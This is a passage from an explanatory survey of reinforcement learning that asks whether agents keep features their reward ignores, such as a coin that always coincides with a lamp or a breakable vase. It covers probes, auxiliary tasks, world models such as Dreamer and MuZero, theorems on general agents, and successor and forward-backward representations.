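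A *sparse autoencoder* is a common tool for separating mixed features. It learns to rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few items from a long list, ideally with each item representing one recognisable thing. In the Heist agent, individual items still responded to several objects. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), which applies the method to robot controllers, also warns against assuming the features will separate perfectly.

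*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a second objective that rewards the autoencoder for learning features from which a linear model can predict the agent's action scores. This helps explain what the agent does, but it would work poorly for finding a feature that represents a coin the agent ignores, because it favours features that already affect the agent's actions.

### Do varied levels produce recognisable features?

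Whether a network has recognisable features may depend on how many levels it was trained on. Researchers trained CoinRun agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two agents for each number of levels. Two of the researchers then judged what share of eight features in each network made sense, for example by consistently responding to the same kind of object. The table gives the averages.

| Training levels | Success on new levels | Features judged interpretable |
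|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of their training levels. The one trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level took, using objects in the background as cues. Such cues stop working once there are too many levels to memorise, and an agent has to recognise enemies and obstacles instead.

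The researchers proposed the *diversity hypothesis*, which holds that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training situations vary enough at the relevant level of abstraction. CoinRun varies the layout of objects, and the features the researchers could interpret were indeed mostly about objects.

The researchers consider the hypothesis highly unproven. The judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend looked clear. They also disagreed widely. For the same agent, trained on 100 levels, one judge gave 52.5% and another 8.75%. The researchers expect a feature to emerge only if it is also relevant to the task, so variety alone isn't enough. A network without recognisable features may still contain the information in a form that a probe could read.

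The evidence on the coin is mixed. The coin was at the end of every level in this version of CoinRun too, yet the researchers found a feature that responded to coins. At one point, the critic's estimate of success jumped from 95% to 98%, apparently because the network mistook a yellowish shape in the background for a coin. But the shape was next to a wall, which may have contributed to the jump, and in Langosco and colleagues' agents the coin made no discernible difference to the critic. Varied layouts may help a network learn what a coin looks like, but the coin is still always at the end of the level.

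### Which repair fits which diagnosis

Different results call for changes to different parts of the agent.

| Result of the tests | Likely fault | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| No probe can read the coin in any layer, though it is visible in the observation | The encoder discards the coin | The encoder, through different experience or an added training signal |
| Only a complicated probe can read it | The encoder mixes the coin with other features | The encoder, or the actor if there is enough varied data to learn from |
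| A simple probe can read it, but changing it does not affect behaviour | The actor ignores the coin | The actor, in situations where the coin and the lamp are apart |
| Changing it affects behaviour, but the agent often follows the lamp | The lamp outweighs the coin | The balance between them, by making it costly to follow the lamp |

The top row corresponds to what Hüyük and colleagues call recognition regret, and the bottom two to decision regret. Improving the encoder may not help if the fault is in a later part of the system. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) examines a world model, a learned model that predicts what happens next, in a simple navigation task. A linear probe could read the agent's position with a correlation of about 0.996, yet the system planned worse than a rival whose representation was no more informative, so the fault was probably in the predictions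 or the planning.

A designer who retrains the actor should also include the lamp in the new episodes, at the end of the corridor away from the coin. Old preferences persisted in Brown and Young's agents unless later training penalised them, so rewarding the agent for reaching a coin in a corridor without a lamp could leave its attraction to lamps intact.

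## Does training an agent to predict more than reward keep the features?

When an encoder discards the coin, the designer can add a training signal that does not depend on reward. An *auxiliary task* is an extra prediction or control problem that trains the same encoder as the main task. The agent then minimises a combined loss,

L = L_RL + λ·L_aux

where L_RL contains the actor's and critic's errors, L_aux is the error of the extra task's own head, and λ sets how much the extra task counts. Once the agent earns reward reliably, L_RL produces only small updates. L_aux may still be large, and the encoder then keeps changing in whatever way reduces it. InFeR has this form too, with the outputs of an untrained network as targets.

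Most research on auxiliary tasks aims at faster learning. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (Ma, Tang and colleagues, 2025) groups them with larger batches and distributed training as ways to get more out of a training budget. But an agent can learn faster while keeping only the features it already needed to earn reward, so better scores alone don't show that an auxiliary task preserved any others.

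### How the prediction target decides what stays

Suppose the corridor contains the coin, the vase and a screen showing random static. All three vary independently, and only the coin affects the reward. The table shows which of them an encoder must represent for an extra head to predict its target as well as possible.

| What the extra head predicts | Coin's end | State of the vase | Static on the screen |
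|---|---|---|---|
| The next reward | needed | not needed | not needed |
| The current image | needed | needed | needed |
| The next image, given the action | needed | needed | not needed |
| The action, given the situations before and after it | not needed | not needed | not needed |

The screen changes at random, so the current static doesn't help predict the next image. Inferring an action requires only the agent's position before and after it, so an encoder trained only to infer actions could lose even the coin.

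None of these targets helps if the coin and the lamp are always at the same end. Given the lamp's position, the coin's position adds no information about images or future states, just as it adds none about reward. A decoder that receives only the lamp's end can draw both objects correctly in every training image. It also doesn't need to receive the position of a bridge that never moves, because it can store that position in its weights. A real network may still encode the coin and the lamp separately, since copying both may be easier than learning that they always match, but the auxiliary loss doesn't guarantee it.

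So auxiliary tasks are best suited to features that vary freely and have no use yet, or that the designer left out of the reward, like the vase. When two features usually coincide, a few episodes in which they don't also help. If the coin and the lamp are at different ends in 2% of episodes, the coin's end adds 0.14 bits to what the lamp's end reveals about the image, and an encoder that drops the coin's end makes some avoidable errors.

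### UNREAL, an early example

*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) introduced an agent called UNREAL. It builds on A3C, an actor-critic algorithm that learns from many copies of the environment in parallel. An image-processing network feeds a memory network, which summarises what the agent has observed so far. The agent also stores its last 2,000 steps and uses them to train on three extra tasks.

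One of these is *pixel control*. UNREAL divides the central 80 × 80 pixels of the image into a 20 × 20 grid of cells. For each of the 400 cells, it uses Q-learning to estimate how much each action would change the pixels there over the next steps. The reward for a cell is the average change in its pixels since the previous frame. The agent never follows the 400 resulting policies. UNREAL learns them only to train the shared network.

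In the reward prediction task, the network receives three successive frames and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Rewards are rare in many games, so UNREAL draws half of the examples from moments just before a reward. This skewed sample cannot bias the critic's estimates, because nothing else uses the predictions. The remaining task, value replay, gives the critic more practice on stored experience. The total loss is

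L = L_A3C + λ_PC·(sum of the 400 pixel-control losses) + λ_RP·L_RP + λ_VR·L_VR

Only pixel control trains the encoder on something other than reward. The other two tasks can help the encoder learn reward-relevant features sooner, but they add no training signal for representing the vase.

Jaderberg and colleagues tested UNREAL on 13 levels of Labyrinth, a first-person 3D game with mazes, fruit to collect and opponents to tag. Averaged over the best three runs on each level, A3C's score was 54% of an expert human's and UNREAL's was 87%. UNREAL matched A3C's best performance with about a tenth of the experience. On 57 Atari games, UNREAL's mean score was 880% of the human score and its median was 250%. UNREAL was also less sensitive than A3C to the choice of learning rate.

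The researchers compared different targets on three of the maze levels. Reconstructing the image sped up early learning but led to lower final scores than plain A3C, perhaps because it used the network's capacity on irrelevant parts of the scene. Predicting how the pixels would change worked better, and learning to control the changes worked best. The researchers illustrate the advantage of control with a baby that wants to see as much red as possible. It has to learn to pick things up, move around, and cry until its parents bring a red object. All of these skills are useful for other goals, and the baby would learn none of them by reconstructing a red image.

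Pixel control can also miss useful features. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that it can bias the encoder towards whatever changes pixel intensity most. In Labyrinth, that could include the walls and floors, which shimmer and pulse. A small, still coin changes few pixels until the agent collects it or moves. The weight λ_PC also needs tuning. Jaderberg and colleagues used a much lower range for Atari than for Labyrinth because pixel changes vary so much between Atari games.

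UNREAL's results are strong evidence that extra tasks can speed up learning and raise scores on the rewarded goal. The experiments did not measure which features the encoder kept, and the agents were tested on the same kinds of levels they trained on.

### Comparing representations instead of pixels

Many later methods avoid predicting pixels. In *contrastive learning*, the encoder learns to give related observations similar representations and other observations different ones. Echchahed and Castro explain that two observations may count as related because they occur close together in time, or because one is an altered copy of the other. A common loss for observations that follow each other is

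L = −log [ exp(s(z_t, z_(t+1))) / Σ_j exp(s(z_t, z_j)) ]

where s measures the similarity of two representations, and the sum runs over the true next observation and a set of decoys. The loss falls as the network gets better at picking the true successor.

This task may need little information, since picking one observation out of 64 takes at most 6 bits. If the pattern on the walls is enough to identify the right one, the encoder can leave out the coin and do just as well. When the related observations are altered copies, the encoder learns to ignore whatever the alteration changes. For example, randomly shifting the colours trains a self-driving car's encoder to ignore colour, which is a problem if a passenger asks for the yellow house.

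*Self-prediction* does without decoys. The network predicts its own next representation from the current one and the action, with the loss

L = ‖g(z_t, a_t) − z_(t+1)‖²

An encoder that turns every observation into the same vector would achieve zero loss, so these methods need a way to prevent this collapse. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) uses redundancy reduction, which pushes the components of the representation to vary and to carry different information.

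Preventing collapse does not determine which features the network keeps. If z contains the agent's position and the lamp's end but not the coin's, the next z doesn't contain the coin's end either, so the network can predict its own representation perfectly without information about the coin. Redundancy reduction encourages the network to fill the representation with varied information, but the texture of the walls could provide that variety as well as the coin could.

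### Which objectives keep enough to act well?

*Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, by Kate Rakelly and colleagues, compares three objectives that idealise many of these methods:

forward information = I(Z_(t+1); Z_t, A_t)

state-only information = I(Z_(t+k); Z_t)

inverse information = I(A_t; Z_(t+k) | Z_t)

Forward information measures how much the current representation and the action together reveal about the next representation. State-only information measures how much the current representation alone reveals about the next one. Inverse information measures how much the representations before and after an action reveal about that action. An objective is *sufficient* if every representation that maximises it separates all states with different optimal action values. Rakelly and colleagues proved that forward information is sufficient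 for every reward function that depends on the state, and that the other two objectives are not.

Their counterexample for state-only information has four states. From states 0 and 3, the agent moves to state 1 or 2, depending on its action. From states 1 and 2, it moves back to 0 or 3. The reward is in state 2, but the action that leads there from state 0 leads to state 1 from state 3. If the agent chooses its actions at random, each next state is as likely from state 0 as from state 3, so an encoder can merge states 0 and 3.

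Merging states 0 and 3 does not lower the state-only objective. With four separate states, the next state has 2 bits of uncertainty, and knowing the current state removes 1 bit. After the merger, the uncertainty falls to 1.5 bits, but knowing the current state still removes 1. Forward information falls from 2 bits to 1 because the current state and action no longer fully determine the next state. In Rakelly and colleagues' calculation, planning with the merged states achieved half the optimal return.

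Inverse information has a different weakness, since a representation trained with it can leave out anything the agent does not control. A car waiting at a red light does not control the light, so its encoder may drop the light's colour. Training the representation to predict the immediate reward as well does not fix this, because two states can give the same reward now but lead to different rewards later.

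To test whether real encoders lose such features, the researchers used a game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained encoders on 50,000 steps of random play, froze them, and then trained agents on top. The encoder trained on inverse information did not capture the fruit's position precisely, and its agent learned more slowly and reached lower final returns. In another version of the game, the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. A single action determines whether the gripper will be open, so its current state does not help predict its future state unless one knows the action. A decoder using the state-only encoder's output could guess whether the gripper was open only about as well as chance. The agent could do no better than move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random.

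The encoder trained on forward information worked in both games, and agents using it did at least as well as agents that learned from reward alone. Adding coloured circles to the background widened the gap between the objectives, and agents trained on images and reward alone did poorly.

This is more direct evidence than a learning curve, because the researchers tested which specific features the encoders had learned or lost when trained without any reward. The conditions were favourable, though, because random play covered all the states, as the proof assumes. An encoder trained in a corridor where the coin and the lamp never separate can maximise forward information with the lamp alone. The guarantee also requires the representation to keep everything that can be predicted, whether or not any task will need it. Rakelly and colleagues suspect that no smaller representation would be enough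 for every possible task.

### World models that reconstruct the image

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, distinguishes world models that predict future observations from those that predict representations, and notes that neither kind has to capture every aspect of the environment. What a world model captures depends on its loss, as with auxiliary tasks.

Dreamer is a family of agents whose world models reconstruct images. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe its third version, DreamerV3. An encoder turns each image into a representation z_t, and a second network keeps a running memory h_t of earlier representations and actions. From h_t and z_t together, the model predicts the reward and whether the episode continues, and reconstructs the image. It also predicts z_t from h_t alone, which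 lets it imagine what comes next without receiving an image. The actor and critic learn from imagined sequences of about 15 steps, made up entirely of representations. The world model's loss is

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1·L_rep

L_pred measures the errors in predicting the image, the reward and whether the episode continues. L_dyn trains the model to predict the next representation, and L_rep trains the encoder to produce representations that are easier to predict. L_rep can therefore push the encoder to drop details that are hard to predict, so its weight affects which features survive. Hafner and colleagues explain that 3D scenes full of unnecessary detail need a strong push towards simplicity, while games in which single pixels matter need a weak one. They give L_rep a small weight and switch off L_dyn and L_rep whenever they fall below about 1.44 bits. With these choices, the same settings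 work for both kinds of environment.

*MuDreamer* (2024) describes reconstruction as forcing all information about the observations through the model's hidden state. But the image error weights things by how many pixels they affect. A one-pixel ball is one of the 4,096 pixels in a 64 × 64 image, so leaving it out barely raises the error. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced DreamerV2, reports that the agent did worse than competing agents on Video Pinball, where the ball is a single pixel. The researchers suspect that reconstruction failed to produce a useful representation of the ball.

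They also tested which errors the representation depends on, by stopping the reward error from training it in one version of DreamerV2 and the image error in another. The table gives the results on 55 Atari games. The last column is the score as a share of the human world record, capped at 1 for each game and then averaged over the games.

| Errors that train the representation | Median score, with a professional gamer at 1 | Average share of the world record |
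|---|---|---|
| Image and reward | 1.64 | 0.25 |
| Image, without reward | 1.68 | 0.24 |
| Reward, without image | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The agent did worse on 51 games without the image error, but improved on some games without the reward error. The researchers suggest that a representation not trained to predict past rewards may generalise better to new situations, though they did not test this on new goals.

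Hafner and colleagues repeated the comparison with DreamerV3 on 14 varied tasks, stopping either the image error or the reward and value errors from training the representation. The 2025 *Nature* version, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, reports the same pattern, with performance depending mainly on reconstruction.

These experiments show that an encoder can learn most of what an agent needs for a high score without any training on reward, which is encouraging for a designer who may change the goal later. But the actor still learned from reward and collected the experience, so reward influenced which images the world model received. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* removes that influence by exploring with a separate policy that isn't trained on task reward. Dreamer's scores also all measure success at the rewarded game, so they don't show whether it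 kept features that the game never needed.

### World models that predict only reward, value and policy

MuZero, which plays board games and Atari, has a world model that never reconstructs observations. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes its three networks. An encoder turns the current state into a representation. A dynamics network takes a representation and an action and predicts the next representation and the reward. A third network outputs a value estimate and a policy. MuZero uses these networks to search through possible sequences of actions before it moves.

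MuZero trains its model by feeding it the actions from a stretch of real experience and comparing the results at each step. The predicted reward should match the real one, the value should match the return, and the suggested policy should match the search's choices. Training doesn't require the predicted representation to match the real next state. If breaking the vase never affects the reward, the model can match all three targets perfectly without representing the vase.

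Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make that standard precise. Planning algorithms repeatedly apply the Bellman update, which turns a function v into a new one by looking one step ahead under a policy π:

T_π v(s) = E[ r + γ·v(s′) ]

where s′ is the next state. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

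In the column world, where only the column affects the reward, suppose a model always predicts the correct column but puts the agent in the top row. For any function v that depends only on the column, this model gives the same updates as the true one. A model of this world covers 36 combinations of cell and action, each with nine probabilities that add up to 1, so 288 numbers are free to vary. Requiring the correct column still leaves 72 of them free, because any split of probability among the three rows is allowed. If the reward later moves to the middle row, the functions that matter depend on the row, and plans made with the model go wrong.

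Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and functions can shrink the set of equivalent models but never enlarge it. If the policies and functions are varied enough, only the true model remains. In the column world, four suitable policies and nine independent functions are enough. A designer can therefore preserve more of the world in the model by training it to support more value functions, but has to choose functions that depend on the features the designer wants to keep.

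Leaving out some details can also be an advantage. A small model trained to predict every transition may use its capacity on the wrong details, and Grimm and colleagues prove that such training can miss a value-equivalent model that the same capacity could represent. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) presents the ability to ignore aspects unrelated to the task as a strength. MuZero's scores show that the approach works when the reward stays the same. In the results that Hafner and colleagues list, Dreamer beats MuZero on Atari overall, but MuZero scores 799 on Breakout to Dreamer's 384. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, MuZero scores 0 and Dreamer 1,852. The two agents differ in too many ways to attribute either gap to reconstruction alone.

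He and colleagues tested how far MuZero's model can be trusted outside its usual behaviour. They trained 30 agents each on balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on Breakout. For a policy π, they compared the true rewards over the next h steps with the rewards that the model predicted:

error = | v_h^π(s) − v̂_h^π(s) |

MuZero's model became less accurate the more a policy differed from the one that had collected the training data, and was generally not accurate enough to evaluate new policies. This limited how much MuZero could improve by planning. The problem is milder in normal use because the search favours actions to which the learned policy already assigns a high probability, and the model is more accurate for those actions. He and colleagues speculate that the model mainly gives MuZero a more powerful representation of its values and policy.

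A new goal usually requires a new policy, so MuZero's model is likely to be least reliable when the goal changes. This is an inference from the results of He and colleagues, who kept the reward the same throughout. They also did not run the same test on a model that reconstructs images, which might have similar trouble with unfamiliar behaviour.

### Generated labels and written descriptions

Choosing a target by hand requires some knowledge of what will matter. *Generating Auxiliary Tasks with Reinforcement Learning* (Goldfeder, So and Lipson, 2025) automates the choice for image classifiers. A reinforcement learning agent gives every training image an extra label, and the classifier learns to predict both this label and the real one. The agent earns more reward when the classifier then does better on its main task, plus a bonus for using a variety of labels.

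The main task in the test was to sort small photographs from the CIFAR-100 dataset into 20 broad categories. The classifier reached 76.2% accuracy when it also predicted generated labels, 75.5% when it also predicted finer categories chosen by people, and 71.9% with no extra task.

This way of choosing labels may not keep features that reward ignores, because the generator is rewarded for improving the main task. Nothing in its training encourages it to preserve a distinction that the main task never uses, so in the corridor it would not be trained to label the vase. The finer categories chosen by people gave slightly lower accuracy, but they required the network to distinguish things that the main task treated as the same.

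Designers can use language to name the features directly. Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to predict a short written description of their situation. The description gives the agent's position and direction, the goal, the current subgoal, what the agent is carrying, and whether its last action brought it closer. The simulator supplies most of the correct answers, and the critic's value estimates determine whether the agent got closer. The policy never receives the description as input. The method, STRAT, adds one head to an agent that otherwise learns by PPO.

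The researchers compared STRAT with plain PPO on 60 tasks in small grid worlds, with ten random seeds each. The agent could see only part of the grid, did not know the goal or the rules, and earned a reward only if it succeeded. Both methods did well when the goal object was already on the grid. STRAT did better on all 15 tasks in which the agent had to make the object by bringing others together and then reach it or pick it up. It also did considerably better on almost half of the tasks that involved placing one object beside another, though neither method did well on that group. Both failed on the hardest group, which required lining objects up along the way.

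Nasir and colleagues then removed parts of the description on two of the tasks where STRAT had helped most. Describing only the goal and subgoal was not enough, and the agent's average return was only around 0.1 on the task they discuss in most detail. Describing only the agent's position and last action worked well. Evidently, including the goal in the training target doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn to reach it.

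They also probed the representations, and report that STRAT makes information such as whether the target is visible easier to read and prevents the loss of rank. This is evidence about features as well as speed. But the comparison is partly confounded. As the researchers note, rank also rises when an agent learns to complete its task, and plain PPO often failed to learn its task.

They describe the predicted text as a readable account of what the agent believes. But the text and the actions come from separate heads, so an agent could correctly report where the coin is and still walk to the lamp.

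### A feature can survive and still lose to a proxy

None of these studies tests goal misgeneralization directly. Jaderberg, Hafner, He, Nasir and their colleagues all evaluated their agents on the reward used in training. Rakelly and colleagues came closer by training encoders without reward, but they then trained the agents on the intended goal. A direct test would train CoinRun agents with and without an auxiliary task on levels where the coin is always at the end, then test them with the coin moved. Probes could show whether the encoder had kept information about the coin, and the agents' behaviour would show whether they went to it.

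The closest evidence is discouraging. Lampinen and colleagues trained their maze agents partly on reconstruction, but the agents still could not reliably find objects in a maze where those objects had never been targets.

An auxiliary task can also change which goal the agent learns, by making some features easier to use. In the earlier two-weight model of the corridor, the lamp's signal is twice as strong as the coin's and contributes four times as much to the decision. Suppose an auxiliary task doubles the coin's signal in the representation before the actor learns from reward. The two signals then contribute equally, and when the coin and the lamp are at opposite ends, the agent goes to each equally often. If the task doubles the lamp's signal instead, the lamp contributes 16 times as much as the coin. An agent trained to 99% certainty then goes to the lamp 98% of the time, up from 94%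 without the auxiliary task. Reconstruction could well strengthen the lamp's signal in this way if the lamp covers more of the image than the coin.

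## Does training on many goals or varied environments make the agent learn them?

Instead of adding auxiliary tasks, a designer can train the agent on more goals or more kinds of situations until it loses reward by ignoring the coin. Reward remains the only training signal.

### How rich is rich enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver et al., 2021) argues that an agent that learns to maximise reward in a rich enough environment will acquire perception, knowledge, language and most other abilities. Its example is an agent that earns 1 point for every round pebble it collects. To collect many, the agent may have to recognise pebbles, learn how tides move them, persuade people to help and perhaps build a company. A reward for pebbles alone could therefore teach an agent a great deal about the world.

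The argument covers only abilities that the agent repeatedly needs in its environment. An agent that ignores the tides collects fewer pebbles, so training pushes it to learn about tides. But if birds nest among the pebbles and crushing their eggs doesn't slow the work, the reward gives the agent no reason to notice the eggs, however long it trains. This doesn't undermine the argument of Silver and colleagues, who ask what could produce intelligence in some form and accept that an agent's experiences shape which abilities it develops. They also offer no guarantee about how much experience the agent would need.

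McGill University lecture slides based on the paper *Reward is Enough* accept the natural world as rich enough but describe most environments in reinforcement learning research as "definitely NOT rich enough". In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) object instead to the assumption that a single number can serve as the reward.

An environment is rich enough for an agent to learn a given feature only if ignoring that feature reduces reward, and does so often enough for training to correct the mistake. Variety alone doesn't ensure this. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on 100,000 levels, but in every level an agent could ignore the coin without losing reward.

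### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

Training on many goals is one way to increase the penalty for discarding a feature, because a feature that is useless for one goal may be essential for another. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a strong version of this idea. If an agent is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals, anyone who can give it goals and watch its choices can work out how its environment behaves.

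The agent receives a goal along with its observations. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent achieves a goal with probability 0.8 and δ is 0.25, this agent must achieve it with probability at least 0.6.

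Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and P̂ the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. For an agent that meets its failure rate on all goals up to depth n, where n is more than 1,

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For goals of depth 101, no failures and a transition with probability one half, the error is at most √(0.5/100), or about 0.07. If the agent achieves goals only half as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most 0.10. More depth makes up for more failures, so even a fairly unreliable agent must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

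The bound is weak for rare events, so it gives little reassurance to a designer worried about rare accidents. If P is 0.01, the same flawless agent can have an error of 0.014, which is larger than the probability. The agent could therefore treat the event as impossible and still be within the bound.

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose the corridor has a button that lights the lamp with probability P each time the agent presses it. The agent must commit with its first move. Going left succeeds if the lamp lights at most r times in the next 50 presses, and going right succeeds if it lights more than r times. This goal has depth 101, with one sub-goal for the first move and two for each press (pressing the button and getting the required result).

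If P is one half, the lamp lights at most 24 times with probability 44% and at most 25 times with probability 56%. A flawless agent therefore goes right when r is 24 and left when r is 25. An observer who raises r one step at a time sees the agent switch at 25 and divides 25 by 50 to get P. An agent that sometimes fails may switch slightly early or late, making the estimate less accurate.

### What the theorem assumes

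Richens and colleagues assume an environment with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, which the agent observes completely. They also assume the agent can get from any state to any other, because the proof requires it to return to the same state for every trial. The vase violates this assumption because no action can repair it once it is broken. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover a corridor with a vase unless someone replaces the vase when it breaks.

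The theorem requires competence at every goal up to depth n, but the proof uses only a small subset of those goals. In experiments, the researchers trained agents on random experience in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee about any of them. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

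An agent trained for one reward has no such guarantee. The procedure works by changing the goal and watching how the agent's choice changes, but this agent has only one goal. In the column world, where the reward is for entering the right-hand column, an agent that always goes right is optimal whether the "up" action moves it up, moves it down or does nothing, so its behaviour gives no information about what "up" does. Richens and colleagues make a similar criticism of the good regulator theorem, an older result often cited as proof that every successful controller contains a model of what it controls. The theorem's "model" can be a policy that takes the same action in every state.

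Training on many goals is not enough if every goal concerns only the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the environment's transition probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for such goals. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

The theorem assumes an agent that is already competent at many goals, and doesn't show that training on many goals produces such an agent. Lampinen and colleagues' maze agents, for example, had practised on many goals but still struggled with objects that had never been targets. The theorem also shows only that the policy contains the information, not whether the agent uses a model to plan.

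### Agents that act at random or see only part of the state

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The agent may now choose its actions partly at random, provided its failure rate is below one half. At exactly one half, it could decide every either-or goal by coin toss, and an observer would learn nothing from its choices. The bound for random agents is looser, at about 0.11 instead of 0.07 for depth 101, no failures and a probability of one half.

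The same bound holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or even when every state looks the same. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without ever being able to tell that it has. After the opening choice, it can wander at random until it happens to press the button often enough, because nothing penalises delay. It only needs to know which of the two outcomes is more likely. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if time mattered, and that it does fail if the goals refer to observations instead of true states. In that case, an agent can be optimal without knowing the world that produces its observations.

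This limits what a designer can conclude about a hidden feature. An agent has to know how the feature behaves if the training goals depend on it, but it may not need to know this if the goals are about what appears on the screen.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The original proof uses goals with a huge number of alternative sequences, but goals need only two alternatives each if the agent doesn't act at random and has a failure rate below one half. The error then shrinks faster, in proportion to log n / n instead of 1/√n.

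### Successor features

In practice, designers often build the ability to change goals into the agent. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward for each step as a weighted sum of features,

r = φ·w = φ_1·w_1 + φ_2·w_2 + …

where φ lists the features of the step and w gives the weight of each in the current task. The agent learns to predict how much of each feature it will accumulate under a policy π:

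ψ^π(s, a) = E[ φ_t + γ·φ_(t+1) + γ²·φ_(t+2) + … ]

These predictions are called *successor features*, and the value of an action is ψ^π(s, a)·w. If the goal changes, the agent can replace w and compute the value of its old policy under the new goal without further training.

Suppose an agent has learned two routes to the coin. Reaching the coin has a weight of 10, and each step has a weight of −1. The table leaves out discounting.

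| Route | Coins reached | Steps | Vases broken | Value if breaking a vase has weight 0 | Value if it has weight −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Around the vase | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

When the designer changes the last weight to −5, the agent immediately switches to the longer route. It can do this because it was already predicting breakages, which mattered to the designer's goal even when they had no effect on the reward.

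But the designer has to include breakages in the list of features. Suppose the list contains only coins and steps, and a third route passes beside the vase in 4 steps without touching it. Successor features only sum the listed features over future steps, so they are (1, 4) for both this route and the route through the vase. The two routes have the same value under any choice of weights, so no new reward based on these features can make the agent prefer the safe one.

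The reward must also be a linear combination of the features for the method to approximate values well, as *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) explains. Suppose one feature records that the agent has reached the coin, another records that it has reached the lamp, and the designer now wants the coin only when the lamp is elsewhere. Reaching the coin alone should earn 1 and reaching the lamp alone should earn 0, so the features' weights must be 1 and 0, respectively. Reaching both then earns 1, when it should earn 0. To represent the goal, the agent needs a third feature for reaching both.

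Predicting breakages doesn't help much if every known route goes through the vase. Barreto and colleagues therefore store successor features for several policies. In each state, the agent works out the value of every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. They prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as each of the stored ones, apart from errors in the predictions. If the stored policies were optimal for tasks with weights w_1, w_2 and so on, the loss on a new task with weights w is at most

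(2 / (1 − γ)) · (φ_max · min_j ‖w − w_j‖ + ε)

where φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector and ε is the largest error in the value estimates. The agent is safe on tasks close to one that it has already solved. A large new penalty for breaking vases may be far from all of them.

The researchers tested successor features on a sequence of 250 tasks, in which an agent crossed four rooms and picked up objects of three kinds. The reward for each kind changed from task to task. A method that reused old policies earned roughly twice the average return of ordinary Q-learning, and successor features more than doubled that again. The agents did well even when they had to learn the features from the rewards in the first 20 tasks. Those tasks already gave varying rewards for all three kinds of object, so training favored features that represented all three.

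A second test used a simulated arm that had to reach one of 12 targets. The agent trained on only 4 of them, but its performance also improved on the other 8. The researchers gave the agent the distances to all 12 targets as features, so it didn't have to discover what would matter later. The result shows that an agent can act on a feature whose weight in training was zero, but not that it would have found the feature itself.

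Successor features also depend on how the environment responds to actions. Lehnert and Littman point out that transfer between tasks assumes that transitions stay the same. If a barrier moves, the old predictions are wrong regardless of the reward weights.

### Forward-backward representations

*Forward-backward representations* avoid the hand-written list. The agent first explores without a reward, or learns from recorded experience, and its designer supplies the reward afterwards. It learns two functions whose product approximates how often a policy will reach each future state and action:

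M(s_f, a_f | s, a, z) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s_f, a_f)·ρ(s_f, a_f)

M is the *successor measure*, the distribution of future states s_f and actions a_f when the agent starts by taking action a in state s. The forward representation F describes where the agent is heading, the backward representation B describes the places it might reach, and z selects one policy from a family. All three are lists of d numbers. ρ is the distribution of states and actions in the data.

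*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the rule for turning a new reward r into a policy. The agent averages the reward times the backward representation over the data,

z_r = E[ r·B ]

and then takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z_r)·z_r. It needs no further training. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) restates the original guarantee, by Touati and Ollivier. If the product matches M exactly and each policy in the family is the best one for its own z, the agent acts optimally for every bounded reward.

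An agent that could optimise any reward would solve much of the problem, since it could not have lost a feature that some reward depends on. But Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact match requires the representation's dimension, d, to be at least the number of states times the number of actions. The column world, with nine cells and four actions, needs 36 numbers, and an environment with continuous states needs infinitely many.

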